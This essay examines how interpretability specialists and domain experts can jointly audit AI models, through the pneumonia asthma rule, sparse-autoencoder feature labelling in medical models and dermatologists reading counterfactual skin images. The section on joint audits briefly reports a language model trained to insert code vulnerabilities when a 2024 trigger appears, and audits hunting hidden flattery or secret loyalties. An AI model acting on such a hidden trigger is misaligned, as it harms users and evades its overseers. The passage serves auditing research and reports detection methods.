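# Combining interpretability specialists and domain experts when auditing AI in medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity

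## What each kind of auditor can establish

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination that ends in a finding about whether the model is fit or safe for a stated use, such as deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. In medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity, interpretability specialists and domain experts can both contribute to that finding. Interpretability specialists study a model's internal computations, or build tools that show what its outputs depend on. Domain experts, such as dermatologists, synthetic chemists and security analysts, are trained in the field where the model is used. Whether a joint audit is worth the effort depends on what each group can establish alone.

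An audit might find that a chest X-ray model is unsafe because its diagnosis of a collapsed lung depends on the drain that doctors insert to treat one. That finding combines four claims, and it doesn't hold if any of them is wrong.

1. *Representation*: the model represents X. Some quantity in its computation tracks a pattern in the images, here a thin bright tube.
2. *Influence*: X changes the output. Take the tube away and the diagnosis changes.
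3. *Correspondence*: X corresponds to Y in the field. The tube is a chest drain.
4. *Acceptability*: Y is acceptable or dangerous in use. A model that recognises patients whom doctors have already treated is little help in finding the untreated ones.

Auditors need access to the model to establish representation and influence. They must at least be able to run it on inputs of their choosing. To assess its internals, they must also read its activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A lung surgeon's experience can't replace this access. Correspondence and acceptability concern lungs, drains and hospital routine. An interpretability specialist could read every number in the network and still not know that the drain is inserted after the diagnosis.

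Representation and influence are also easy to confuse. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model may encode a patient's race or sex, but that it is unclear how to establish whether the model uses that information. Researchers usually detect encoding with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe's predictions of sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays with those of three radiologists who had over ten years' experience. The model encoded more of this information than the radiologists could see in the images. This shows that the model represents the information, but not that the information influences its output. The result also shows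 a limit of domain expertise, since radiologists who cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray cannot tell by looking at it that a model's activations contain that information.

### The asthma rule

A case from the 1990s involves all four claims. A multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) But the team judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

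The reason came from another model the team had trained on the same data, a rule learner that was less accurate but produced rules a person could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The modellers noticed the problem. As Caruana (2017) writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." They took it to the doctors at the next project meeting, who said, after some thought, that it was probably a true pattern. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted these patients at once, some straight to intensive care. The patients had probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a magazine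 retelling, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, researchers and doctors notice the problem together, but Caruana worked on the project, and in his account the modellers noticed the rule and the doctors explained it.

Auditors could establish representation and influence for the rule learner by reading its rule. Doctors established correspondence by explaining that "asthma" in these records stood in for fast and intensive treatment. The rule was unacceptable for the plan to send low-risk patients home, because that plan would have withdrawn the care that made the asthmatic patients low-risk. But as Caruana notes, an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it is accurate for that purpose. A finding about acceptability therefore applies to a model in a particular use.

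Nobody established whether the neural networks represented the pattern or whether it influenced their predictions. The 2015 paper argues that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too"; the slides for Caruana's 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, say "probably" instead. The team could have checked by switching the asthma entry from yes to no and comparing the predictions, and they knew several ways to repair the network if they found the problem. They decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that no one had suspected. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have scored them as low-risk too. Testing an opaque model for a suspected pattern is fairly easy, but it is much harder to know which patterns to suspect.

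Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, 14,199 patients with 46 recorded facts about each, using a model that is both accurate and readable. It computes the log-odds of death as a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for a single fact such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of facts. For a patient at the baseline, with about a 10% chance of dying, a curve that adds one point raises the chance to about 23%. The model has 56 graphs, few enough for a person to look through in one sitting, and its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph showed the old pattern, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, neither of which had come up in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, and recommend investigating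 further before deciding whether to remove or redraw those curves. Either change is quick to make because each graph contributes separately to the sum.

A readable graph can still mislead someone who doesn't know the field. In one graph, the curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contain no patients in that range, but the flat stretch looks like a medical fact about safe heart rates. The records held a zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate staff had not measured or had assumed was normal.

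### Four tools for models that are harder to read

Interpretability specialists have to build their own description of how an image or language model works, because these models do not come as a set of readable graphs. The tools they use support different claims.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. For an image classifier, a common method estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels accordingly. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* gives the example of a map that highlights the hip joint. The model might be responding to the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how well the socket covers it. The map looks the same in each case, so it is evidence of where the influence lies but doesn't identify which feature the model is responding to.

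A counterfactual is a version of an input altered just enough to change the model's answer. In the pneumonia data, it could be the same patient with the asthma entry changed from yes to no. If that change alone moves the patient from the outpatient group to the admission group, the answer depends on asthma. With images, software redraws the picture, for example by darkening a mole, until a classifier's answer changes from benign to malignant. Dermatologists have examined such images to work out what skin-lesion classifiers depend on.

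Sparse autoencoders provide evidence of representation from a network's activations. A single number in the activations often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many non-zero entries. Ideally, each entry becomes a feature that responds to one recognisable kind of input. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, which might activate features for Shakespeare, literature and nature. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes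 a short description of what they share.

To establish that a feature influences a model's output, the specialist must intervene on the activations by changing the feature's value while the model is running and observing the output. Hussein and colleagues strengthen a "cats" feature and show how the model's responses change. Khosravi gives a medical example from research at the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model was given the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs and raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to enquire about, the model answered visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed a feature labelled "preeclampsia", the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is good evidence that the feature influences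 the answer, but someone with medical knowledge is needed to recognise that both symptoms are sensible to ask about and that a doctor would expect this change.

### The case for joint audits

The argument for combining interpretability specialists and domain experts has three premises, each open to challenge. First, a model's answers don't fully reveal the reasons behind them, so somebody has to examine the model as well. Second, examining the model's internals isn't enough to establish what the findings mean, so somebody who knows the field has to interpret them. Third, few people have both skills, so the work usually requires at least two people.

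Two models can give identical answers through different computations, and one of them may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection to the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Later researchers showed that probes on the model's activations could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

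If an auditor who tests only outputs misses a fault, one reply is that the auditor should have tested more thoroughly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that output testing gives results faithful to how the system behaves in practice and demands less technical skill. Output testing also did better in the most direct comparison so far. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had an AI agent try to find them with various tools. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without using the target's internals, by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which do use the internals, gave little benefit on any type of target. Barez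 and colleagues likewise report that current internal tools bring no clear gain to such agents.

This is strong evidence, but only for audits in which an AI agent, rather than a human specialist, uses the tools to find out what a language model does. An auditor with that task and a limited budget should probably start with outputs. The evidence doesn't carry over to the pneumonia case, where testing on held-out patients would have supported the asthma pattern because those patients had received the same intensive care. A better test would need asthmatic patients with pneumonia whom doctors had sent home, but Caruana and colleagues observe that altering patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. The premise therefore holds up best where no acceptable test can reproduce the conditions of use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that access to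 internals permits stronger attacks on the model, and that auditors also need records of its training and data. The doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was similar background knowledge about how the data came about, which neither the outputs nor the weights contained.

The asthma rule also most clearly supports the premise about internals and meaning, because everyone could read the rule and the modellers still had to ask what it meant. With neural networks, even identifying the mechanism is difficult. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small networks that found many different circuits (sets of components that account for a behaviour) and several valid interpretations of each circuit, all of which passed strict causal tests. Interpretability tools can also return findings when a model has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025),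 a probe on a language model with random weights still predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

The most serious objection to joint audits seems to me to be that domain experts could make them worse. If many explanations fit the same internals, a doctor will supply a persuasive one, and the audit will end with more confidence without being more accurate. A partial answer is to put experts' interpretations through checks that they could fail. One check is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) did this with a model for CT and MRI scans in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. Their autoencoders could rebuild the random copy's activations almost as well as the trained model's, but the result was of little use for identifying anatomy, with an AUC of at most 0.65 against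 0.907 for the trained model's original activations. Another check is to treat the interpretation as a prediction about the field. For example, hospital records could confirm or refute the claim that asthmatic patients went to intensive care sooner.

AI might be able to interpret an image model's features and save doctors' time, but Wesp and colleagues tested this without any clinicians. They had a medical vision-language model describe 100 features from each of two image models, then had a separate copy of it pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 70 features from one model and 83 from the other. But the wrong options were descriptions of other features drawn at random, and the scans excluded pathological cases. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

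The premise about scarce skills is the least secure of the three. It is unclear how scarce they are, and some people have both. Khosravi is a radiology resident with six years of machine learning experience, and Caruana's slides thank two collaborators who hold both an MD and a PhD. Common sense caught the asthma rule because almost everybody knows asthma is bad for the lungs. One could argue from this case that a modeller with common sense could do most of the audit alone, but common sense would not have told the modellers why the patients survived, and it helps much less with an unusual reagent or a line in a network log. Dual training has a similar limit, because a radiologist who can read activations is still a layperson when the model under audit plans chemical syntheses.

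## Giving medical names to a model's internal features

The label "preeclampsia" on the feature that Anthropic's researchers suppressed came from outside the model. The feature itself is a direction in the model's activations, with a value that rises on some inputs and stays at zero on others. A label is a short guess, by a person or an AI, about which inputs make the value rise. A feature can be real and influence the answer even when its label is wrong, in which case the audit reports that the model relies on something it doesn't.

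*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) includes an example of a language model feature that is easy to mislabel. The feature, labelled "Lapse Feature", fires (takes a value above zero) on a sentence about a prolapsed heart valve and on another about a prolapsed uterus. These sentences fit at least three explanations: the feature may respond to the letters "lapse", to the word "prolapse", or to the idea of an organ slipping out of place. A sentence about a patient's relapse would test the first explanation, and a sentence saying that the womb has dropped into the vagina, without using the word "prolapse", would test the third. An interpretability specialist can run both tests in seconds, but a doctor is more likely to think of the second test.

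A feature's label can be too broad, covering inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, or too narrow, leaving out inputs on which it does. It can also name something that accompanies the real trigger, such as a chest drain when the feature responds to a collapsed lung. This last error is hard to catch because the label is still a good predictor of when the feature fires, as long as drains and collapsed lungs occur together.

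### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, set out the standard equations before adapting them to chest X-rays. Let x be the list of activations for one input. The encoder turns it into a longer list h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights that the autoencoder learns, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is the value of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction in the activations. Training minimises

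L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the values in h and multiplies the total by λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. In the X-ray study, x has 768 entries and h has 49,152.

The penalty grows with the size of each value as well as with the number of active features, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strongly features fire. Abdulaal and colleagues reduce this problem with a separate gate that determines whether a feature fires. Another solution is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) do this for a medical search model in *Explanations that Transfer*, with 3,072 features of which at most 64 are active on any text.

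Nothing in these equations refers to medicine. The loss rewards a compact reconstruction, which may split one diagnosis across several features or merge two diagnoses that often occur together. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting weights learn substantially different features. An auditor who finds no feature for a suspected shortcut therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

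### From the strongest examples to a label

Most studies label features in much the same way. Bouchacourt and Brison, who work at the French health technology company Doctolib, describe the steps in detail:

1. For each feature, collect the five passages and five search queries on which it fires most strongly.
2. Add two passages on which it doesn't fire.
3. Give all of these, with the firing values, to a language model. They used a small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model.
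4. Ask it what the firing texts have in common, from the broad subject down to the specific, and have it use the non-firing texts to rule out what both groups share.
5. Have it settle on the simplest account that fits, and write a topic of one to three words, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords.

One feature got the topic "bone" this way, with a description that mentions bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and cells.

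Ten texts are a small sample, and because they are the extreme cases, a label written from them describes strong firings better than weak ones. Bouchacourt and Brison had MedGemma use the label to estimate the probability that a feature would fire on a new text. The estimates averaged 0.46 when the feature was among the text's five strongest, 0.13 when it was active but among the weakest, and 0.06 when it didn't fire.

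The worked examples they use to explain search results also contain labels that look wrong. A feature labelled "pandemic impact" fires on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life and on a passage that answers it, though neither mentions a pandemic. The feature probably responds to the impact of illness more generally, and was labelled too narrowly because pandemics dominated its strongest examples.

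The label "laboratory" has the opposite fault. One query is about the laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, so any clinician would expect the "laboratory" feature to be active on it. The feature is at zero, apparently because the word "laboratory" never appears in the passage.

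This error matters because the features determine the search ranking. The model scores a passage by multiplying each feature's value on the query by its value on the passage and adding up the products. A study of acne patients, which doesn't cover newborns, gets 0.150 from "retinoids", 0.056 from "laboratory" and 0.050 from "surveillance". The passage with the answer gets 0.099 from "retinoids" and 0.044 from "infant health", but nothing from "laboratory" or "surveillance". The acne study ranks fourth and the answer twenty-third. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but it takes some medical knowledge to see that monitoring for adult acne doesn't answer a question about newborns.

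### How medical studies have tested their labels

In five other medical studies, an AI wrote the labels, and none reports in its main text that a clinician tested any of them. The studies differ in what the AI could see and in how hard the test was.

Abdulaal and colleagues labelled features of an X-ray model called Rad-DINO by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the radiologists' reports, but not the X-rays, for the images that activated each feature most strongly. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, also gave their labelling AI only text, although the model they studied, Microsoft's MAIRA-2, takes in X-rays as well. They used only text because researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4o and related models read chest X-rays. This choice is reasonable for finding diseases but poor for finding shortcuts.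 Labels written from reports can cover only what radiologists write down, and radiologists have little reason to mention a scanner's characteristic noise or a hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

A specialist radiologist took part in the Rad-DINO study, but only at the end. Abdulaal and colleagues built a system, SAE-Rad, that looks up the labels of the features active on a new X-ray and has a language model turn them into a report. The radiologist reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports by this system and two others. SAE-Rad's sentences needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors. This supports the labels indirectly, but it doesn't show which ones are right, because each report draws on many labels and the language model can compensate for a bad one.

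Bouzid and colleagues tested the labels themselves, and on nearly every feature. For each of 16,299 features, GPT-4o wrote a label from 50 examples and then used it to predict firing on up to 200 others, about half of them firings. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision P, the share of predicted firings that occur, with recall R, the share of actual firings that the label predicts:

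F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Even 0.75 is modest, because a label so vague that the AI answers yes every time gets an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). Recall was consistently higher than precision, which means the labels tended to be too broad. Seventeen features shared one label about comparing current and earlier images.

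Other studies have reported mainly their best features, so it is hard to tell whether 1.8% is unusually low. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 distinct labels for features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. MedGemma wrote each label from X-rays, then used it to sort X-rays that activated the feature from those that didn't, with more than 70% accuracy where chance is 50%. Many labels are very specific. One, which scored 73%, describes a severe collapsed right lung with air under the skin and several lines or tubes in place. The score doesn't show whether the feature responds to the lung, the air or the tubes. A radiologist could separate them by choosing X-rays of collapsed lungs before treatment and X-rays in which a drain remains after the lung has re-expanded.

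A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature is medically interesting either. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders exclusively on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general-purpose ones for the same language models. The medical autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variation in the activations, and their features included infectious mononucleosis (F1 of 1.00) and taste sensations (0.94). But the general-purpose features included the word "often" (0.98) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94). The abstract says that human evaluations confirmed the clinical meaning of the medical features, but the paper describes only automated evaluations.

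The test by Wesp and colleagues, in which MedGemma picked the right description of a feature out of five, was easier than it appears. One copy of MedGemma wrote the description from a set of images, and another copy saw the same images when choosing among the five, so the test didn't measure whether a description predicts which new scans activate the feature. The 100 features tested for each model were also the ones that scored best on a measure of how consistently a feature responds to the same organs.

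| Model examined | What the labelling AI saw | Test of the labels | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-DINO (chest X-rays) | Radiologists' reports | Quality of reports built from the labels; redrawn X-rays for two features | One radiologist reviewed finished reports |
| MAIRA-2 (X-rays and text) | Text only | AI predicted firing on new examples | None in the main text |
| MedCLIP (chest X-rays) | X-rays | AI sorted firing from non-firing X-rays | None reported |
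| Gemma-2 (medical text) | Medical questions and answers | AI predicted firing on new examples | Mentioned in the abstract, not described |
| BiomedParse and DINOv3 (CT and MRI) | Scans with details of patient and scan | AI chose among five labels for the same scans | None |
| BGE (medical search) | Passages and queries | AI, then clinicians, predicted firing on new passages | Five clinicians tested 30 labels |

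### Five clinicians and thirty features

The last row covers the study by Bouchacourt and Brison, who gave five clinicians who work with Doctolib the labels of 30 features, each paired with one passage. In 15 of the 30 pairs, the feature fired on the passage. Each clinician independently rated whether the feature would fire, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes), and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

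The clinicians' average ratings correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were missed firings. The correlation between average rating and actual firing was 0.81, and the AUROC (also called AUC) was 0.92.

It is the most direct evidence in these studies that clinicians can use AI-written labels to predict what a model's features do. But the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60, out of 2,379, that had scored best in the automated test. Across all 2,379 features, MedGemma's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with actual firing and an AUROC of 0.74. The clinicians had the easiest features, their five opinions were averaged, and the study doesn't give MedGemma's score on the same 30 passages, so the gap between 0.44 and 0.81 shouldn't be read as the value of medical training.

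The study also didn't include a comparison group without medical training. The researchers had told the labelling AI to use plain language and avoid abbreviations, and a lay reader could probably match the label "bone" to a passage about bone grafts. The non-firing passages made the task easier still, because a passage chosen from all those on which a feature doesn't fire will usually be about something unrelated. A harder test would use near misses, such as a passage on liver function tests for the label "laboratory". Bouzid and colleagues suggest adding such examples when an AI writes the labels, and clinicians would be well placed to supply them.

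The absence of false positives is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If clinicians using these labels would wrongly predict firing on a share f of non-firing passages, the chance of seeing no errors in 15 tries is (1 − f)¹⁵. That chance is still 5% when f is 0.18, so by the usual standard the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 18%.

This matters because most features fire rarely. If a feature fires on one passage in a thousand, 100,000 passages contain 100 firings. Clinicians who catch 80% of firings, as they did here (12 of 15), would predict 80 of them. At a false-positive rate of 18%, they would also predict about 18,000 firings that don't occur, so more than 99% of their predictions would be wrong. The true rate may be far lower than 18%, but it would have to be about 0.08% for even half of their predictions to be right. To show that it is that low, clinicians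 would have to judge roughly 3,700 non-firing passages without a single error.

The average feature in this autoencoder fires on about one text in 48, not one in a thousand, because 64 of the 3,072 features are active on each text. At that frequency, the same 18% would still make about nine in ten predicted firings wrong. An auditor who wants to find every patient record that a feature affects should therefore read the feature's value directly instead of relying on its label. The label is more useful for explaining a firing that the auditor has already observed.

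### Suppressing features that look like artefacts

Once a feature has a name, developers can try to remove its influence. An obvious target is an artefact, a pattern caused by how a laboratory prepared or scanned the tissue rather than by the patient's disease. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EXPOSE* with a pathology model they used to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery.

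The researchers began with 8,141 pairs of images, each pair showing the same tissue under two acquisition set-ups. They used an autoencoder to turn the pathology model's output into 3,840 features, and trained a simple classifier to identify an image's set-up from these features. They ranked the features by their weight in the classifier, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and trained the relapse predictor on the rest. They tested the predictor on images from both set-ups and from four others that neither it nor the autoencoder had been trained on.

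The gains were small. On the two familiar set-ups, suppressing 256 features raised the average AUROC from 0.693 to 0.696, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On the four new set-ups, raising the average from 0.609 to 0.622 required suppressing 3,500 features, 91% of the total. The original model, without an autoencoder, had scored 0.614, and on one of the four it still did better than any version with an autoencoder.

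It is hard to believe that 91% of the features are artefacts. The classifier only ranks features by how well they distinguish two set-ups, and the researchers chose the cut-offs by how well the relapse predictor then performed. They also looked at the images on which the highest-ranked features fired most strongly. Some features responded to empty background, as an artefact might, but others responded to similar tissue regions under both set-ups. Those tissue features could carry information about both the scanner and the tumour, in which case zeroing them removes both.

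Witte and colleagues used an automatic method, without a pathologist, to choose which features to suppress. They leave expert review of a shorter list to future work, and contrast their method with ProtoMIL, an earlier system in which experts pick out irrelevant patterns such as ink or staining. The automatic choice is easier to defend here than in most audits because the paired images show the same tissue, so any consistent difference within a pair must come from the laboratory or the scanner.

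That reasoning fails between hospitals because their patients also differ. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, a feature that predicts the hospital may be responding to advanced cancer, and a developer who suppresses it will make the model worse at its task. The classifier can't distinguish advanced cancer from a difference in staining. A pathologist might be able to by looking at the tissue and asking how each hospital selects and prepares its cases. The interpretability specialist can help by checking whether the feature still distinguishes the hospitals among patients whose tumours are at the same stage.

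Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on what the model is for. One of MAIRA-2's best-scoring labels, with an F1 of 0.96, is about the placement or removal of chest tubes. In a model that looks for untreated collapsed lungs, such a feature would be a shortcut. But MAIRA-2 drafts radiology reports, which should mention the tube, and Bouzid and colleagues suggest strengthening such features to get fuller descriptions of medical devices. An interpretability specialist can't tell from the activations whether a feature is an artefact, and a radiologist can't tell without knowing where the hospital will use the model.

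Even when everyone agrees on the target, changing the feature may have a different effect. Bouzid and colleagues also hoped to stop MAIRA-2 from inventing notes about phone calls to other doctors. One feature has a label about reporting findings immediately by telephone, and an F1 of 0.86. They strengthened it by adding its direction to the model's activations as the model wrote. This changed unrelated content in more than half of the reports and almost never produced the intended change. One new report added a small collapsed lung on the right and fluid around the left lung, but still mentioned no phone call.

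For every feature tested, attempts to change only the intended content succeeded in at most 11.3% of reports. Features with large side effects when strengthened also tended to have them when weakened, as a developer would do to suppress an artefact. An AI judge scored these changes. The label had passed its test because it predicted when the feature fires, but that test doesn't measure how the feature affects the report. Before anyone suppresses a feature in a model that doctors use, a radiologist should compare reports from before and after the change, including findings that the label doesn't mention.

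## Doctors reading altered images to find what a classifier uses

Doctors can compare a counterfactual image with the original themselves and describe in medical terms what changed along with the classifier's answer. Two research teams have run joint audits this way. One worked with two dermatologists on five skin-cancer classifiers. The other, at Google, showed altered eye photographs and chest X-rays to a panel of engineers, clinicians and social scientists.

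### Training a generator to change only what matters

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited how five classifiers distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. ModelDerm is an academic classifier, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduces a 2017 classifier known for "dermatologist-level" performance, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. The method requires the full network, which the developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share. The team extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files.

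Dermatologists describe moles by properties such as how many colours they contain or how regular the pigment is, and several of these properties can appear in the same patch of skin. The team first tried three kinds of saliency map but learned little from them except that a classifier may focus on the lesion.

They then trained a second network, a generator, to redraw the images. It takes an image and a target, which is one of ten bands of classifier output between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant), and returns an altered image. Training minimises

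L = L_real + L_target + 3 L_return

L_real is high when a third network, the discriminator, can distinguish altered images from real ones. L_target is high when the classifier's output on the altered image is far from the target. L_return is high when the generator can't reverse its own changes. If it redraws a malignant-looking mole as benign and then redraws the result as malignant, the final image should nearly match the original. This discourages needless changes, because the generator would have to undo them. DeGrave and colleagues adapted a published method that gave L_return a weight of 100. They lowered the weight until they could see the alterations and settled on 3, so the size of the differences partly depends on their choice.

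DeGrave and colleagues' main improvement was to have the discriminator compare altered images with real images of every kind. In the earlier method, it compares each altered image only with real images that get the same classifier output, so the generator may copy anything those images have in common, including things the classifier ignores.

To test the change, they trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it could not have learned to use them as a sign of melanoma. They then trained both versions of the generator on images in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The new generator left the dot unchanged, but the old one altered it, which could have led an auditor to report a shortcut that didn't exist. This is a good test because the team knew the right answer in advance, but skin properties that usually occur together are harder to separate than a melanoma and a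 dot in the corner.

For each image, the generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. In one example, Scanoma scored the original at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94, with a cut-off of 0.50. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other. If the generator blurs fine detail or shifts colours in everything it produces, both versions will have the same flaw, so the dermatologists won't mistake it for something the classifier uses.

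### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

The team used one set of 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and another of 889 clinical images, taken with ordinary cameras. They built a separate generator for each classifier on each set, ten in all, and each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

Before the main comparison, the team discarded pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's cut-off, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. The team kept an image only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. That left 92 clinical images, which the team used along with 100 dermoscopic ones. With one pair per image for each classifier, the full set had 960 pairs. The dermatologists took about half an hour per 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours each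 for the whole set.

The dermatologists worked independently. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, then listed the features that differed and noted which image had more of each. A program shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers and randomly placed the version scored as malignant on the left or right, so the dermatologists didn't know which version that was or which classifier had scored it.

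For the first 100 pairs, the doctors described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped similar terms, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry. For the remaining pairs, the doctors could choose from the resulting list or write their own descriptions. A ready-made checklist for diagnosing melanoma would have been quicker, but it would probably have left out the camera's colour balance.

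The paper credits Cai and Daneshjou with analysing the images, so the two dermatologists were apparently also co-authors. Blinding kept them from favouring a classifier but not from expecting odd cues in general, and the form they filled in had a separate category for background skin.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The darker version was nearly always the malignant one, as a dermatologist would expect. The version with more colours was also usually the malignant one. Some classifiers responded to irregular pigment networks or to a blue-white veil over the lesion, both of which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma.

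The results for background skin were less reassuring. Brown spots around the lesion moved some classifiers towards malignant and others towards benign. Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images but sometimes with the malignant version in clinical ones. More textured skin made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to classify a lesion as benign. Pinker skin made DeepDerm more likely to classify it as benign but Scanoma more likely to classify it as malignant. Someone without medical knowledge can see the problem, because the same cue can't be a sound reason for opposite conclusions about the same disease.

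How often the dermatologists noted a cue is only a rough guide to how much it matters, because the frequency also depends on how many images have room for the change, what the generator can easily draw and what a dermatologist readily notices. DeGrave (2024) gives a later account of the audit in a doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, and reports that the two dermatologists typically agreed on whether a cue had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave therefore warns against fine comparisons of the extent of an effect.

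### The classifier that disagreed, and a test with colour

The dermatologists mostly agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, which had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, meaning that it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance predicts. ModelDerm tended to score darker lesions as more benign. For one melanoma it missed, the version it scored as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair.

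ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on clinical images, and it had the lowest accuracy of the five classifiers on dermoscopic ones. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have revealed the problem without a generator or a dermatologist. The joint audit added a reason for the poor performance, which could help a developer decide what to fix. Agreement with dermatologists can't replace a measure of accuracy, since Scanoma agreed with them most on both sets of images even though other classifiers were more accurate.

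The dermatologists' note that skin was "pinker" could refer to inflamed skin or to the light in the room. Colour is one of the few cues that a program can change without changing anything else. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, using a colour space that stores brightness separately so that brightness stayed the same, and recorded each classifier's output. Pinker images made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, in line with the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which could change the classification of lesions near a cut-off.

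This is strong evidence of influence, because it uses real photographs and doesn't depend on the generator. It also supports the view that "pinker" meant lighting or camera settings, since the program tinted the whole image. But the team could not test most of the other cues this way, because no available technique could reliably add an irregular pigment network, for instance, without changing anything else.

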